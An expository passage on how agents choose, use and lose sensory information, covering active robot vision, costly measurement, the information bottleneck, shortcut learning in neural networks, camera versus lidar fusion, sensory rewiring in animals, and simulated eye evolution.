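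In *EyeRobot 2.0*, Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to choose where to look. Its stereo camera stays still, but software turns the two images towards a chosen point and processes their centres in more detail. One part of the system selects the object to look at. It gets a higher reward when the resulting view makes it easier to predict what a human operator did next in recorded demonstrations, so nobody has to label where the robot should look.

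Most robots of this kind also have wrist cameras. Without them, a standard system's success rate fell from 52% to 27%. The robot that chose where to look had no wrist cameras. It succeeded in 69% of trials on tasks where the standard system's wrist cameras had a clear view, compared with 64% for the standard system. On tasks where the held object blocked the wrist cameras, it succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 22%. Its camera recorded the necessary details, but a system that processed the whole image evenly made poor use of them.

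Measurements often cost something. *Cost of Sensing in Optimal Control* (2026) adds this cost to the usual costs of controlling a system and lets the controller switch sensing on and off. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study cases in which measuring also does harm later. They split the advantage of a measurement into two parts:

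advantage of measuring = immediate benefit + delayed effect

The immediate benefit comes from making a better choice now and is never negative for an agent that chooses optimally, but the delayed effect can be negative.

Suppose a robot gains 1 point if it turns towards its charger, which is equally likely to be on the left or right. If it guesses, it can expect 0.5 points. Scanning first would show it the charger and raise that to 1 point, but the power used would lower its later score by 0.2 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so the robot should scan. If it were already 90% sure of the side, scanning would gain it only 0.1 points, so it should turn without scanning.

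Gao and colleagues applied this to simulated users of an app that encourages walking. The app can send a survey to find out how committed a user is, but too many surveys make users less responsive. When surveys did no harm, sending one every day worked best. When they did some harm but knowing the user's commitment was valuable enough, an agent that chose when to send them did best. In several other cases where surveys did harm, never sending one worked best.

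Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, trained an agent to fertilise simulated wheat. Each week it could measure several properties of the crop and soil, as well as a random number unrelated to either. One unit of cost was roughly the price of a kilogram of wheat.

| Measurement | Cost | Times per year when free | Times per year at this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 5 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
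| Soil moisture | 5 | 25.2 | 4.8 |
| Nitrogen taken up by the crop | 20 | 19.9 | 0.6 |
| Nitrogen in the soil | 20 | 26.9 | 0.3 |
| Plant mass above ground | 25 | 24.2 | 0.2 |
| Random number | 10 | 23.5 | 0.2 |

When measurements were free, the agent looked at the random number about as often as anything else, so how often an agent takes a free measurement is weak evidence of whether it uses the result. Median yields were 7.86 tonnes per hectare with free measurements, 7.46 with realistic costs, and 7.30 with a fixed fertiliser schedule. The difference between the last two is small next to the variation between years, and the simulated measurements had no errors.

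Doctors face the same trade-off when they order tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into a game in which a doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and must request every further finding. Doctors diagnosed 20% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,963 per case. OpenAI's model o3 reached 78.6% but spent $7,850. When the same model simulated a panel of five doctors, including one who chose tests to distinguish between the leading explanations and one who vetoed expensive tests of little use, it reached 79.9% at $2,397. Choosing tests more carefully thus cut the cost by more than two thirds without reducing accuracy.

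### What learning for a task throws away

An agent with limited memory or computing power also has to choose what to keep of the readings it already has. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, makes this an optimisation problem. Let Y be the reading, Z what the agent keeps of it, and T whatever the task depends on. The agent should make the following as small as possible:

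I(Y; Z) − β I(Z; T)

Here I(Y; Z) is the number of bits Z contains about the reading Y, and I(Z; T) is the number it contains about T. The constant β sets how many bits of storage one bit of information about T is worth.

Suppose a robot on the conveyor belt senses colour and temperature, which are now independent, and has to predict whether an object is metal. Half the objects are hot and half are metal. Temperature predicts metal correctly 90% of the time, and colour doesn't help. Storing the temperature takes one bit and provides 0.53 bits of information about whether the object is metal, so storing it in full is better than dropping it if β is above 1/0.53, or about 1.9. The robot can also store a noisy version of the temperature, which is worthwhile once β is above about 1.6. Storing the colour takes another bit and provides no information about whether the object is metal, so the robot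 should drop it whatever β is. As β grows, the agent keeps all the information about T and still drops the rest.

In reinforcement learning, what matters is usually the reward. Two world states s and s' can share a group if every action u brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group G:

r(s, u) = r(s', u) and P(G | s, u) = P(G | s', u)

This is like the splitting procedure that Ay and Löhr's outside observer uses, except that it starts from rewards instead of readings. In the corridor of four tiles, suppose the lamp may be on or off and the robot gets a reward for reaching the charger on tile 1. The eight combinations of tile and lamp form only four groups, because the lamp affects neither the reward nor the robot's movement.

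Some successful agents use models of this kind. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go, plans with a model that predicts rewards, how well the program will eventually do and which moves it will favour. The model does not have to reconstruct the board. Tang and colleagues point out that a model can be good enough for planning without being able to reproduce an agent's full input.

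This is a disadvantage when the task changes. If the robot in the corridor now has to switch off the lamp, its model has no variable for whether the lamp is on. Its light sensor still responds to the lamp, so it can learn to tell whether the lamp is on, but it needs new readings to do so. An agent that had kept its old recordings could learn from those instead.

### Does evolution favour true perception?

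The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection has shaped human perception in much the same way, to guide useful behaviour rather than to represent the world as it is. He compares objects in space and time to icons on a computer screen, which help the user because they hide what happens inside the machine.

Suppose an animal chooses between two pools, each equally likely to have a water level of 1, 2, 3 or 4. Levels 2 and 3 are worth 3 points, but 1 is too shallow and 4 is dangerously deep, so both are worth nothing. If the animal's senses only distinguish low {1, 2} from high {3, 4}, both groups are worth 1.5 points on average and the animal can do no better than choose at random. If they only distinguish good {2, 3} from bad {1, 4}, it can choose a good pool whenever there is one, and gets 2.25 points on average. Selection would favour the second animal, although its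 senses don't preserve the order of the levels.

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, including Hoffman, generalise this. They compare an animal that works out the most likely state of the world and acts on it with one that responds only to expected payoffs. If payoffs and prior probabilities vary freely and the animals have n possible perceptions, the second strategy does strictly better with a probability of at least

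(n − 3)/(n − 1)

This is 80% for n = 11 and approaches 100% as n grows.

One objection is that the truth-seeking animal is needlessly handicapped by treating its best guess as certain. Suppose a berry has a 0.6 probability of being edible and a 0.4 probability of being poisonous, and that an animal gains 3 points by eating an edible berry and loses 10 by eating a poisonous one. The truth-seeking animal assumes the berry is edible, eats it and loses 2.2 points on average. An animal that took both probabilities into account would leave the berry alone without giving up an accurate picture of the world.

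Another objection is that an animal's goals change. Dividing pools into good and bad is useful for drinking, but an animal that also needs deep water to escape from predators has to separate high from low as well. The two divisions together identify every level. *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations of evolution to argue that senses that must serve many goals come to represent the world accurately. The theorem that general agents must have learned a predictive model supports a similar conclusion.

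Critics also argue that Hoffman's conclusion undermines his premises, since people learned about evolution by observing organisms in space and time. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract mathematics of selection. Even if so, "good" in the example corresponds to a real group of water levels. The argument shows that selection can favour some distinctions over others, which is much weaker than his claim that nothing in the world resembles what people perceive.

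### Neglected inputs and shortcuts

A learner can also drop distinctions it will need later in the same task. This often happens when a network has several kinds of input and relies on whichever is easiest to learn from, a problem known as modality competition.

Suppose a network has to output a target t, which is either 1 or −1, and has two input channels, c₁ = 3t and c₂ = t, either of which is enough to determine t. The network's output is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂, and both weights start at zero. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the size of its channel, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. Once the output is correct, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, there is no error left to correct and w₂ stops growing. The first channel then supplies 90% of the output and the second only 10%. If the first channel fails, the output drops to a tenth of what it should be.

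One remedy is to switch channels off at random during training. If the network is equally likely to receive both channels, only the first, or only the second, the average squared error is smallest when each channel contributes two thirds of t. Either channel alone then gives a usable answer, but the two together overshoot, producing 1.33t.

Real networks show similar problems. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2020) trained networks to recognise actions in videos. A network that received only the pictures was right 72.6% of the time, while one that also received the sound was right 71.4% of the time. The researchers found that the channels overfit, or begin to memorise the training examples, at different speeds. When they adjusted each channel's influence on training to account for this, the combined network did better than the one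 with pictures alone.

A network can sometimes nearly ignore a channel because it can get many training examples right without it. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) examined a large set of questions about pictures. "Tennis" was the answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", so a network could often be right without using the picture. They rebalanced the set by pairing each question with a second, similar picture that had a different answer.

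A shortcut can also lie within a single channel. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 96% of the time and a standard vision network's 22%. Texture and shape usually agree in ordinary photographs, so training on them did little to make the network rely on shape. After training on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings, the network matched the shape 81% of the time. As with the earthworms and the coated sticks, only cases in which the cues disagreed showed which one the network used.

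### Cameras, lidar and conflicting readings

Carmakers disagree about whether to avoid conflicts between sensors or learn to resolve them. Tesla's self-driving system relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with radar and laser scanners (lidar). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called lidar a fool's errand (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). In 2025 he argued that extra sensors make driving less safe, because when lidar or radar conflicts with the cameras, it is unclear which the car should rely on.

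Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, takes the opposite view, saying that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before they are good enough to drive without a person at the wheel, according to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*. Cameras supply detailed colour pictures, lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions, and radar measures speed directly. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo also rejects gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a driverless one, which it calls a "false summit".

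In principle, Musk's question has an answer. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead in one case out of 1,000. The lidar detects 99% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of clear cases, while the camera misses 5% of obstacles and almost never raises a false alarm. If the lidar detects something and the camera does not, and their errors are independent, the odds of an obstacle are about

(1/999) × (0.99/0.001) × 0.05 ≈ 1/20

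The car should brake if a collision would be more than 20 times as bad as braking for nothing, which it almost certainly would be. Neither sensor overrides the other. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal driver cannot do worse with the lidar than without it, because it could ignore the extra readings.

Real systems, unlike ideal ones, have to learn how far to trust each sensor, and disagreements may be too rare in training for them to learn this well. Averaging works for small differences in height, but it makes no sense when one sensor detects an obstacle and the other does not. The sensors' errors also may not be independent, because heavy rain can affect both cameras and lidar. Musk's argument is therefore about how well engineers can combine sensors rather than how much information the sensors provide.

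Waymo has the stronger record so far. 中财网's *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in 14 US cities and provided around 500,000 paid trips a week, while Tesla was still testing and planned to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel or pedals. This shows that cars with several kinds of sensor can work at scale, but it doesn't rule out that cars with only cameras could too. More sensors also don't solve every problem, since both companies' cars still fail to recognise unusual situations reliably, according to Weißenberg's *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (2026).

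### The limit on what learning can recover

Better learning can make a sensor seem more capable than people thought by using information its output already contained. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. The network could tell a man's eye from a woman's about 97% of the time when given one photograph of each, which eye doctors had not known how to do.

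A network cannot recover a distinction that its input lacks. If X is the world state, Y the reading and Z whatever a trained network calculates from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This result, the data processing inequality, holds for any size of network and any amount of training. Training can still add general knowledge from other sources. If the temperature robot labels thousands of objects, the colour robot can learn from those labels that red ones are usually hot, and so be right about most of them. But it will give the same answer for a red, hot object and a red, cold one. To tell them apart, it needs a new message, an action whose result depends on temperature, or another sensor.

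## What happens when sensors are added, removed or rerouted

Biologists and engineers have altered agents' sensors while leaving the rest of each agent almost unchanged. The results help separate what depends on the sensors from what depends on the architecture behind them.

### A human pigment in a mouse's eye

Mice see colour with two types of cones, which are light-sensitive cells in the retina. In 2007, Gerald Jacobs and colleagues reported experiments on mice with the human gene for a third pigment, which people use to detect long wavelengths. The mouse pigments absorb best at 360 and 511 nanometres and the human one at 556, according to *Distinct Contributions of Rod, Cone, and Melanopsin Photoreceptors to Encoding Irradiance*. The human gene replaces the gene for the 511-nanometre pigment, which is on the X chromosome. Females have two X chromosomes, but each cell uses only one, so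 a female with one copy of each gene has the human pigment in some cones and the 511-nanometre pigment in others.

A cone's response depends only on how much light it absorbs. Suppose the mouse pigment absorbs 80% of a green light and 20% of an orange one, while the human pigment absorbs 70% and 50%:

| Light | Mouse-pigment cones | Human-pigment cones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, brightness 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
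| Orange, brightness 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Orange, brightness 2.14 | 0.43 | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| Orange, brightness 4 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.40 |

A mouse with only the mouse pigment confuses the green light with the brightest orange light, and a mouse with only the human pigment confuses it with the dimmest. Replacing one pigment with the other therefore only changes which lights the mouse confuses. A mouse with both pigments could tell green from orange at any brightness, but only if its brain compares the two signals. If its brain averages them, the mouse will confuse the green light with an orange light of brightness 2.14.

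There is evidence that the brain both compares and averages the two pigments' signals. Females with both pigments can make some colour discriminations that require three types of cone, according to *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*. But *The Optokinetic Reflex as a Tool for Quantitative Analyses* used orange and grey stripes to test a reflex that makes a mouse's eyes follow moving stripes. The reflex is weakest when the two colours look equally bright to the mouse, which took a grey about 10% brighter in mice with the human pigment than in mice with the mouse pigment. In mice with both, the response dipped less, and over a wider range of greys, which suggests that the reflex uses roughly the average of the two signals. The same cones can thus provide a new distinction to one part of the brain and not to another.

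These mice had the extra pigment from birth. In 2009, Katherine Mancuso and colleagues reported that adult monkeys can also use an added pigment. They injected the gene for a missing pigment into the eyes of colour-blind squirrel monkeys, which then learned to distinguish colours they had always confused. *Plasticity in perception* concludes that even an adult brain can use the added signals, but that it is unclear how much it relies on existing pathways and how much it recalibrates them.

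To compare cones, a brain has to know which pigment each one contains, but the cones do not signal this directly. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* shows that the correlations between cones contain enough information to sort them. Suppose neighbouring cones signal b − c if they have the mouse pigment and b + c if they have the human pigment, where b is brightness and c depends on colour, and each cone adds independent noise. If b has variance 1, and c and the noise each have variance 0.1, the correlation between two cones is (1 + 0.1)/1.2 = 0.92 if they have the same pigment and (1 − 0.1)/1.2 = 0.75 if they don't. Nobody has shown that a brain sorts its cones this way. But the paper points out that if a new pigment is of some use immediately, selection can preserve it while the brain's methods for using it improve.

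### New distinctions and new experiences

A monkey that passes a colour test it used to fail can now tell those colours apart, but the test does not show what they look like to it. For example, it might tell a reddish patch from a grey one because the reddish patch now looks slightly bluer. The monkey would then be using a colour it could already see, not seeing a new one.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, showed five people a colour outside the range of normal vision. People have S, M and L cones, which respond to short, medium and long wavelengths. Their ranges overlap, so any natural light that stimulates M cones also stimulates S or L cones. To stimulate M cones alone, Fong and colleagues mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each person's retina, tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and aimed 100,000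 laser pulses a second at individual cones. Each person saw a coloured square nearly twice as wide as the full moon, slightly to one side of where they were looking.

When the laser targeted only M cones, people saw an extremely saturated blue-green, which the researchers named "olo". Every participant had to dilute it with white light before it matched light of a single wavelength, the most saturated kind of natural light. When the researchers aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, the square took on the laser's ordinary colour.

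Three of the five people were co-authors who knew the purpose of the experiment but not which condition they were seeing. In a second test, which was harder to influence through expectations, people had to judge the direction of a red line on an olo background. They could do this reliably when the aim was accurate but had to guess when it was not.

Fong and colleagues estimate that the targeted cones captured only a third of the laser light that cones absorbed, while the rest leaked into their neighbours. In one participant, 32% of the cones were M cones. If the leaked light was spread over the cone types in proportion to their numbers, aiming at M cones gave them about 1/3 + (2/3) × 0.32 = 55% of the absorbed light, compared with 32% without aiming.

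The people in this experiment had no new type of sensor, but their existing cones sent a combination of signals that they never send in ordinary vision. People described the result with words such as "teal" and "green", so their brains apparently treated the signal as a more extreme version of a familiar colour. Fong and colleagues suggest using the method to make some of a colour-blind person's cones respond as if they contained a third pigment. The person could then describe what this looked like, which the monkeys could not do.

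Experience can also change when the sensors stay the same. *Plasticity in perception* describes glasses that filter out certain wavelengths to strengthen the contrast between reds and greens for people with colour vision deficiencies. After a few days, wearers reported stronger contrasts even with the glasses off, although their cones had not changed.

### Light sent to the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of one-day-old ferrets to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reported that the animals' auditory cortex developed groups of neurons that preferred lines of a particular orientation, as the visual cortex does. But Sur told MIT News that the arrangement was less orderly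 than in visual cortex.

Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the group tested how the ferrets interpreted these signals. The researchers rewired only one half of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go left when light reached the normal half and right when they heard a sound. If light reaching the rewired half seemed like a sound, the ferrets should have gone right, but they went left. Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual, though the test shows only that they gave the response they had learned for light.

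Further tests showed that the ferrets needed the rewired cortex for this. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the normal visual relay had little effect on how well they detected light on the rewired side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could barely detect that light, although they still responded to sound.

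The neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer nevertheless deny that this is reorganisation. By their definition, a brain area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it does not normally perform, and thereby contributes to behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex did receive a new input, and its orientation map looked like a new computation. But the ferrets didn't need such a map to detect a light. They could also distinguish wide stripes from narrow ones through the rewired pathway, but this doesn't show that they used orientation. Makin and Krakauer therefore prefer an explanation that the experimenters had also proposed, that the primary sensory areas all process their input in similar ways. On this view, the auditory cortex could process visual input because it already had a suitable architecture.

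### Seeing through another sense

A sensory substitution device uses one sense to deliver information that people normally get from another. For example, it can turn camera pictures into patterns of electrical stimulation on the tongue. The receptors in the tongue stay the same, but their readings now depend on the light reaching the camera. A blind person using the device can tell a raised arm from a lowered one across a room. Learning to use such a device takes months (Tang and Ha, 2021, *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*).

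Makin and Krakauer cite a study of people blind from birth who had trained intensively with a sensory substitution device. Body shapes conveyed by the device activated a brain area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people. This area also responds when blind or sighted people feel a model of a hand. It seems to perform the same task even when a different sense supplies the information.

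Experiments on deaf cats provide stronger evidence, because researchers can switch off parts of a cat's brain temporarily by cooling them. In one study of three cats that had been deaf since shortly after birth, cooling one side of the brain had these effects on the cats' ability to turn towards things on the opposite side:

| Area cooled | Hearing cats | Deaf cats |
|---|---|---|
| Higher auditory area that locates sounds | miss sounds, still find lights | miss lights |
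| Visual area | miss lights, still find sounds | miss lights |
| Primary auditory cortex | miss sounds | still find lights |

In the deaf cats, the higher auditory area that normally locates sounds had become necessary for locating lights. The cats also still needed the visual area, but the primary auditory cortex contributed nothing. Makin and Krakauer infer that the higher auditory area can locate things whichever sense detects them, and that it uses signals the visual cortex has already processed.

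### Taking a sensor away

Some children born with dense cataracts can see to some extent immediately after surgery, even at the age of 12, according to Makin and Krakauer. These children are also susceptible to visual illusions. This suggests that brain areas don't readily take on new functions, since another function might otherwise have taken over the children's visual areas before the surgery. The children may have had a little vision before the operation, but experiments on fish have shown that working visual circuits can form without any activity during development.

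Losing input can still cause lasting harm. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months, most neurons in the primary visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and the kittens saw very poorly with the closed eye once it was opened. Closing an adult cat's eye had a much smaller effect. Makin and Krakauer argue that the open eye's existing connections became stronger, while the neurons stopped responding to the closed eye. They say the open eye needed no new connections, because most of these neurons respond to both eyes in an ordinary cat. They are disputing a common textbook description, in which the open eye takes over neurons from the closed one.

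In adults, the brain's map of a body part can persist after the part is lost. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) reports scans of three people taken before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. According to the summary in *Pandora's Box*, the brain's representation of the missing hand persisted. Earlier accounts had held that neighbouring parts of the map, such as the face, take over the area. The sample is small, but the researchers could compare each person's scans from before and after the amputation, which is impossible in studies that begin afterwards. Makin was also one of the researchers, so the study is further evidence for the position from the same group, not independent support.

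### Replies from studies of blindness

The main challenge to Makin and Krakauer is that, in people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken language, mental arithmetic and tasks that demand self-control, all of which have little to do with perception. In *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) take this as evidence that the developing cortex can take on a wide range of functions.

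Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's definition as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. But they doubt that strengthening existing inputs can explain why these responses depend on the task and its difficulty. In blind people, for example, the visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar, and those with stronger responses understand such sentences better. They still use "reorganisation" for changes in when an area becomes active and which other areas it works with, without claiming that it performs an entirely new computation, so part of the dispute is about what the word means.

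The correlation with understanding does not show that the visual cortex helps process language. Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex can disrupt Braille reading and the processing of word meanings in blind people, but Makin and Krakauer object that its effects spread to other areas. They also find it suspicious that stimulating the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than stimulating the area for touch in the reading hand.

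Some of the brain changes that follow blindness depend on the age at which people lose their sight. According to *Neuroplasticity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, large-scale changes between the senses occur only in people who lack a sense from birth. Xiao and colleagues agree that the responses to language and mathematics are stronger in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, but report that people who go blind later can also come to use part of the visual system to recognise voices.

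*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared resting brain scans of 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In blind adults, activity in the visual cortex is more strongly correlated with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in reasoning and planning, than with activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement. In sighted adults it is the other way round. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of blind adults, and their primary visual cortex was in between the two adult groups.

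This supports Makin and Krakauer's claim that the visual cortex of blind people does not need new inputs. But it also suggests that vision changes these links as a sighted child grows up, so sighted adults are a poor guide to what the brain was like before blindness affected it.

### Controllers with shuffled inputs

Engineers can test rerouting more precisely, because they can swap a controller's inputs without altering anything else. An ordinary neural network has separate weights for each input, so it fails if its velocity reading arrives where it expects a position. Tang and Ha designed a controller for which the order of the inputs doesn't matter. It sends every input through its own copy of the same small network. Each copy also receives the controller's last action, and it has a memory or access to several recent readings. Its message consists of a value v and information that determines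 how much weight a the value gets. The controller then adds up the messages:

m = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Swapping two inputs changes only the order of the terms in the sum, so the total stays the same. The copies have to infer what their inputs mean from how those inputs change over time and respond to actions. The controller does not need labels for its signals, and neither did the simulated rat's head that counted the dimensions of space.

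Tang and Ha tested it on a cart that has to swing up and balance a pole, using five inputs, and on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which has 28:

| Controller | Cart and pole | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, usual order | 593 | 2,700 |
| Ordinary network, shuffled | 38 | 232 |
| Tang and Ha's, shuffled | 471 | 2,576 |

Tang and Ha's cart controller did slightly worse than an ordinary one with its inputs in the usual order, because it needs time to work out which input is which. Five inputs can arrive in 5! = 120 different orders, and the ordinary network has the right one built in. But when Tang and Ha added five inputs of pure noise, their controller still scored 461 without retraining.

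The cost became larger when the order kept changing:

| Inputs reshuffled | Cart and pole | Ant | Pong | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| Every 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| Every 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Not again | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

In Pong and the racing game, the inputs were small patches of the picture. The Pong controller went from winning every point to losing almost all of them (scores run from −21 to 21), while the racing controller's performance barely dropped.

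Learning to cope with shuffled patches also helped when Tang and Ha replaced the grass in the racing game with each of four pictures. The ten-patch agent, which had coped with new colours and a red blob, scored below −50 on all four, while a version with the new input layer scored between 171 and 661.

Unlike shuffling, which keeps every reading available, moving a robot's camera changes the readings themselves. Suppose a robot has learned to reach for whatever its camera shows, and somebody moves the camera 5 cm to the left. Objects now appear 5 cm further right relative to the camera, so the robot reaches 5 cm too far to the right. Ignoring the order of the inputs would not correct this. The robot could still succeed if it steered by the distance between its gripper and the object in the picture, because both would shift together.

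Adapting to a new body is harder than adapting to changed sensors, because the actions change too. Tang and Ha's controller keeps working when its inputs are shuffled, but not when its outputs are. They expect a controller would need feedback, including rewards, to learn what each output does.

### Eyes that evolve with their controllers

In all these cases, someone changed the sensors of an agent whose architecture had developed for different ones. In *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), simulated agents instead evolved their eyes and learned to use them. All populations started from an agent with one eye and one light sensor. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the number of eyes, their positions and the number of light sensors in each. Every agent learned a task from scratch by reinforcement learning, and the more successful designs shaped the next generation.

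One task was to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most agents had seven eyes spread around the body, each with four light sensors. Another task was to find food among objects that differed only in the rotation of the pattern on them. For this task, the agents evolved two forward-facing eyes, each with 225 light sensors. The starting point and the learning method were the same, so the task must have caused the difference. But the simulation does not separate the effect of sensors from that of architecture, because every additional eye came with its own small processing network.

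Tiwary and colleagues then fixed the layout of the food-finding eyes and let only the pupil evolve. It shrank to a pinhole, which made the picture sharper but also darker and noisier. After 30 generations, they allowed the material in front of the pupil to bend light. Performance fell at first because the new shapes were random, but eventually a focusing lens and a larger pupil evolved, giving the agents both a sharp picture and enough light.

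A further experiment varied the sharpness of vision and the size of the agent's neural network independently. Larger networks performed better only if vision was sharp enough. Remembering more past images could partly make up for a small network, especially when the agent had to track moving objects.

Some of the results depend on how the simulation was designed. In the maze, new light sensors could only be added in a horizontal row, so the agents could not have evolved anything like the square eyes of the food finders. The maze eyes resemble those of an unusual group of parasitic insects more than typical insect eyes. Tiwary and colleagues think this is because their simulation leaves out effects that favour ordinary compound eyes, such as how tightly the units can be packed and how nerve cells combine their signals.

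Each agent also had only one task, whereas a real animal uses the same eyes to find food, avoid obstacles and escape from predators. The simulated light had no polarisation or detailed spectrum. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which models the evolution of colour vision in a similar way, describes such work as a way to test hypotheses rather than a replay of evolutionary history. Such simulations can show that a task is enough to produce a certain kind of eye under the simulated conditions, but real eyes of that kind may have evolved for other reasons.
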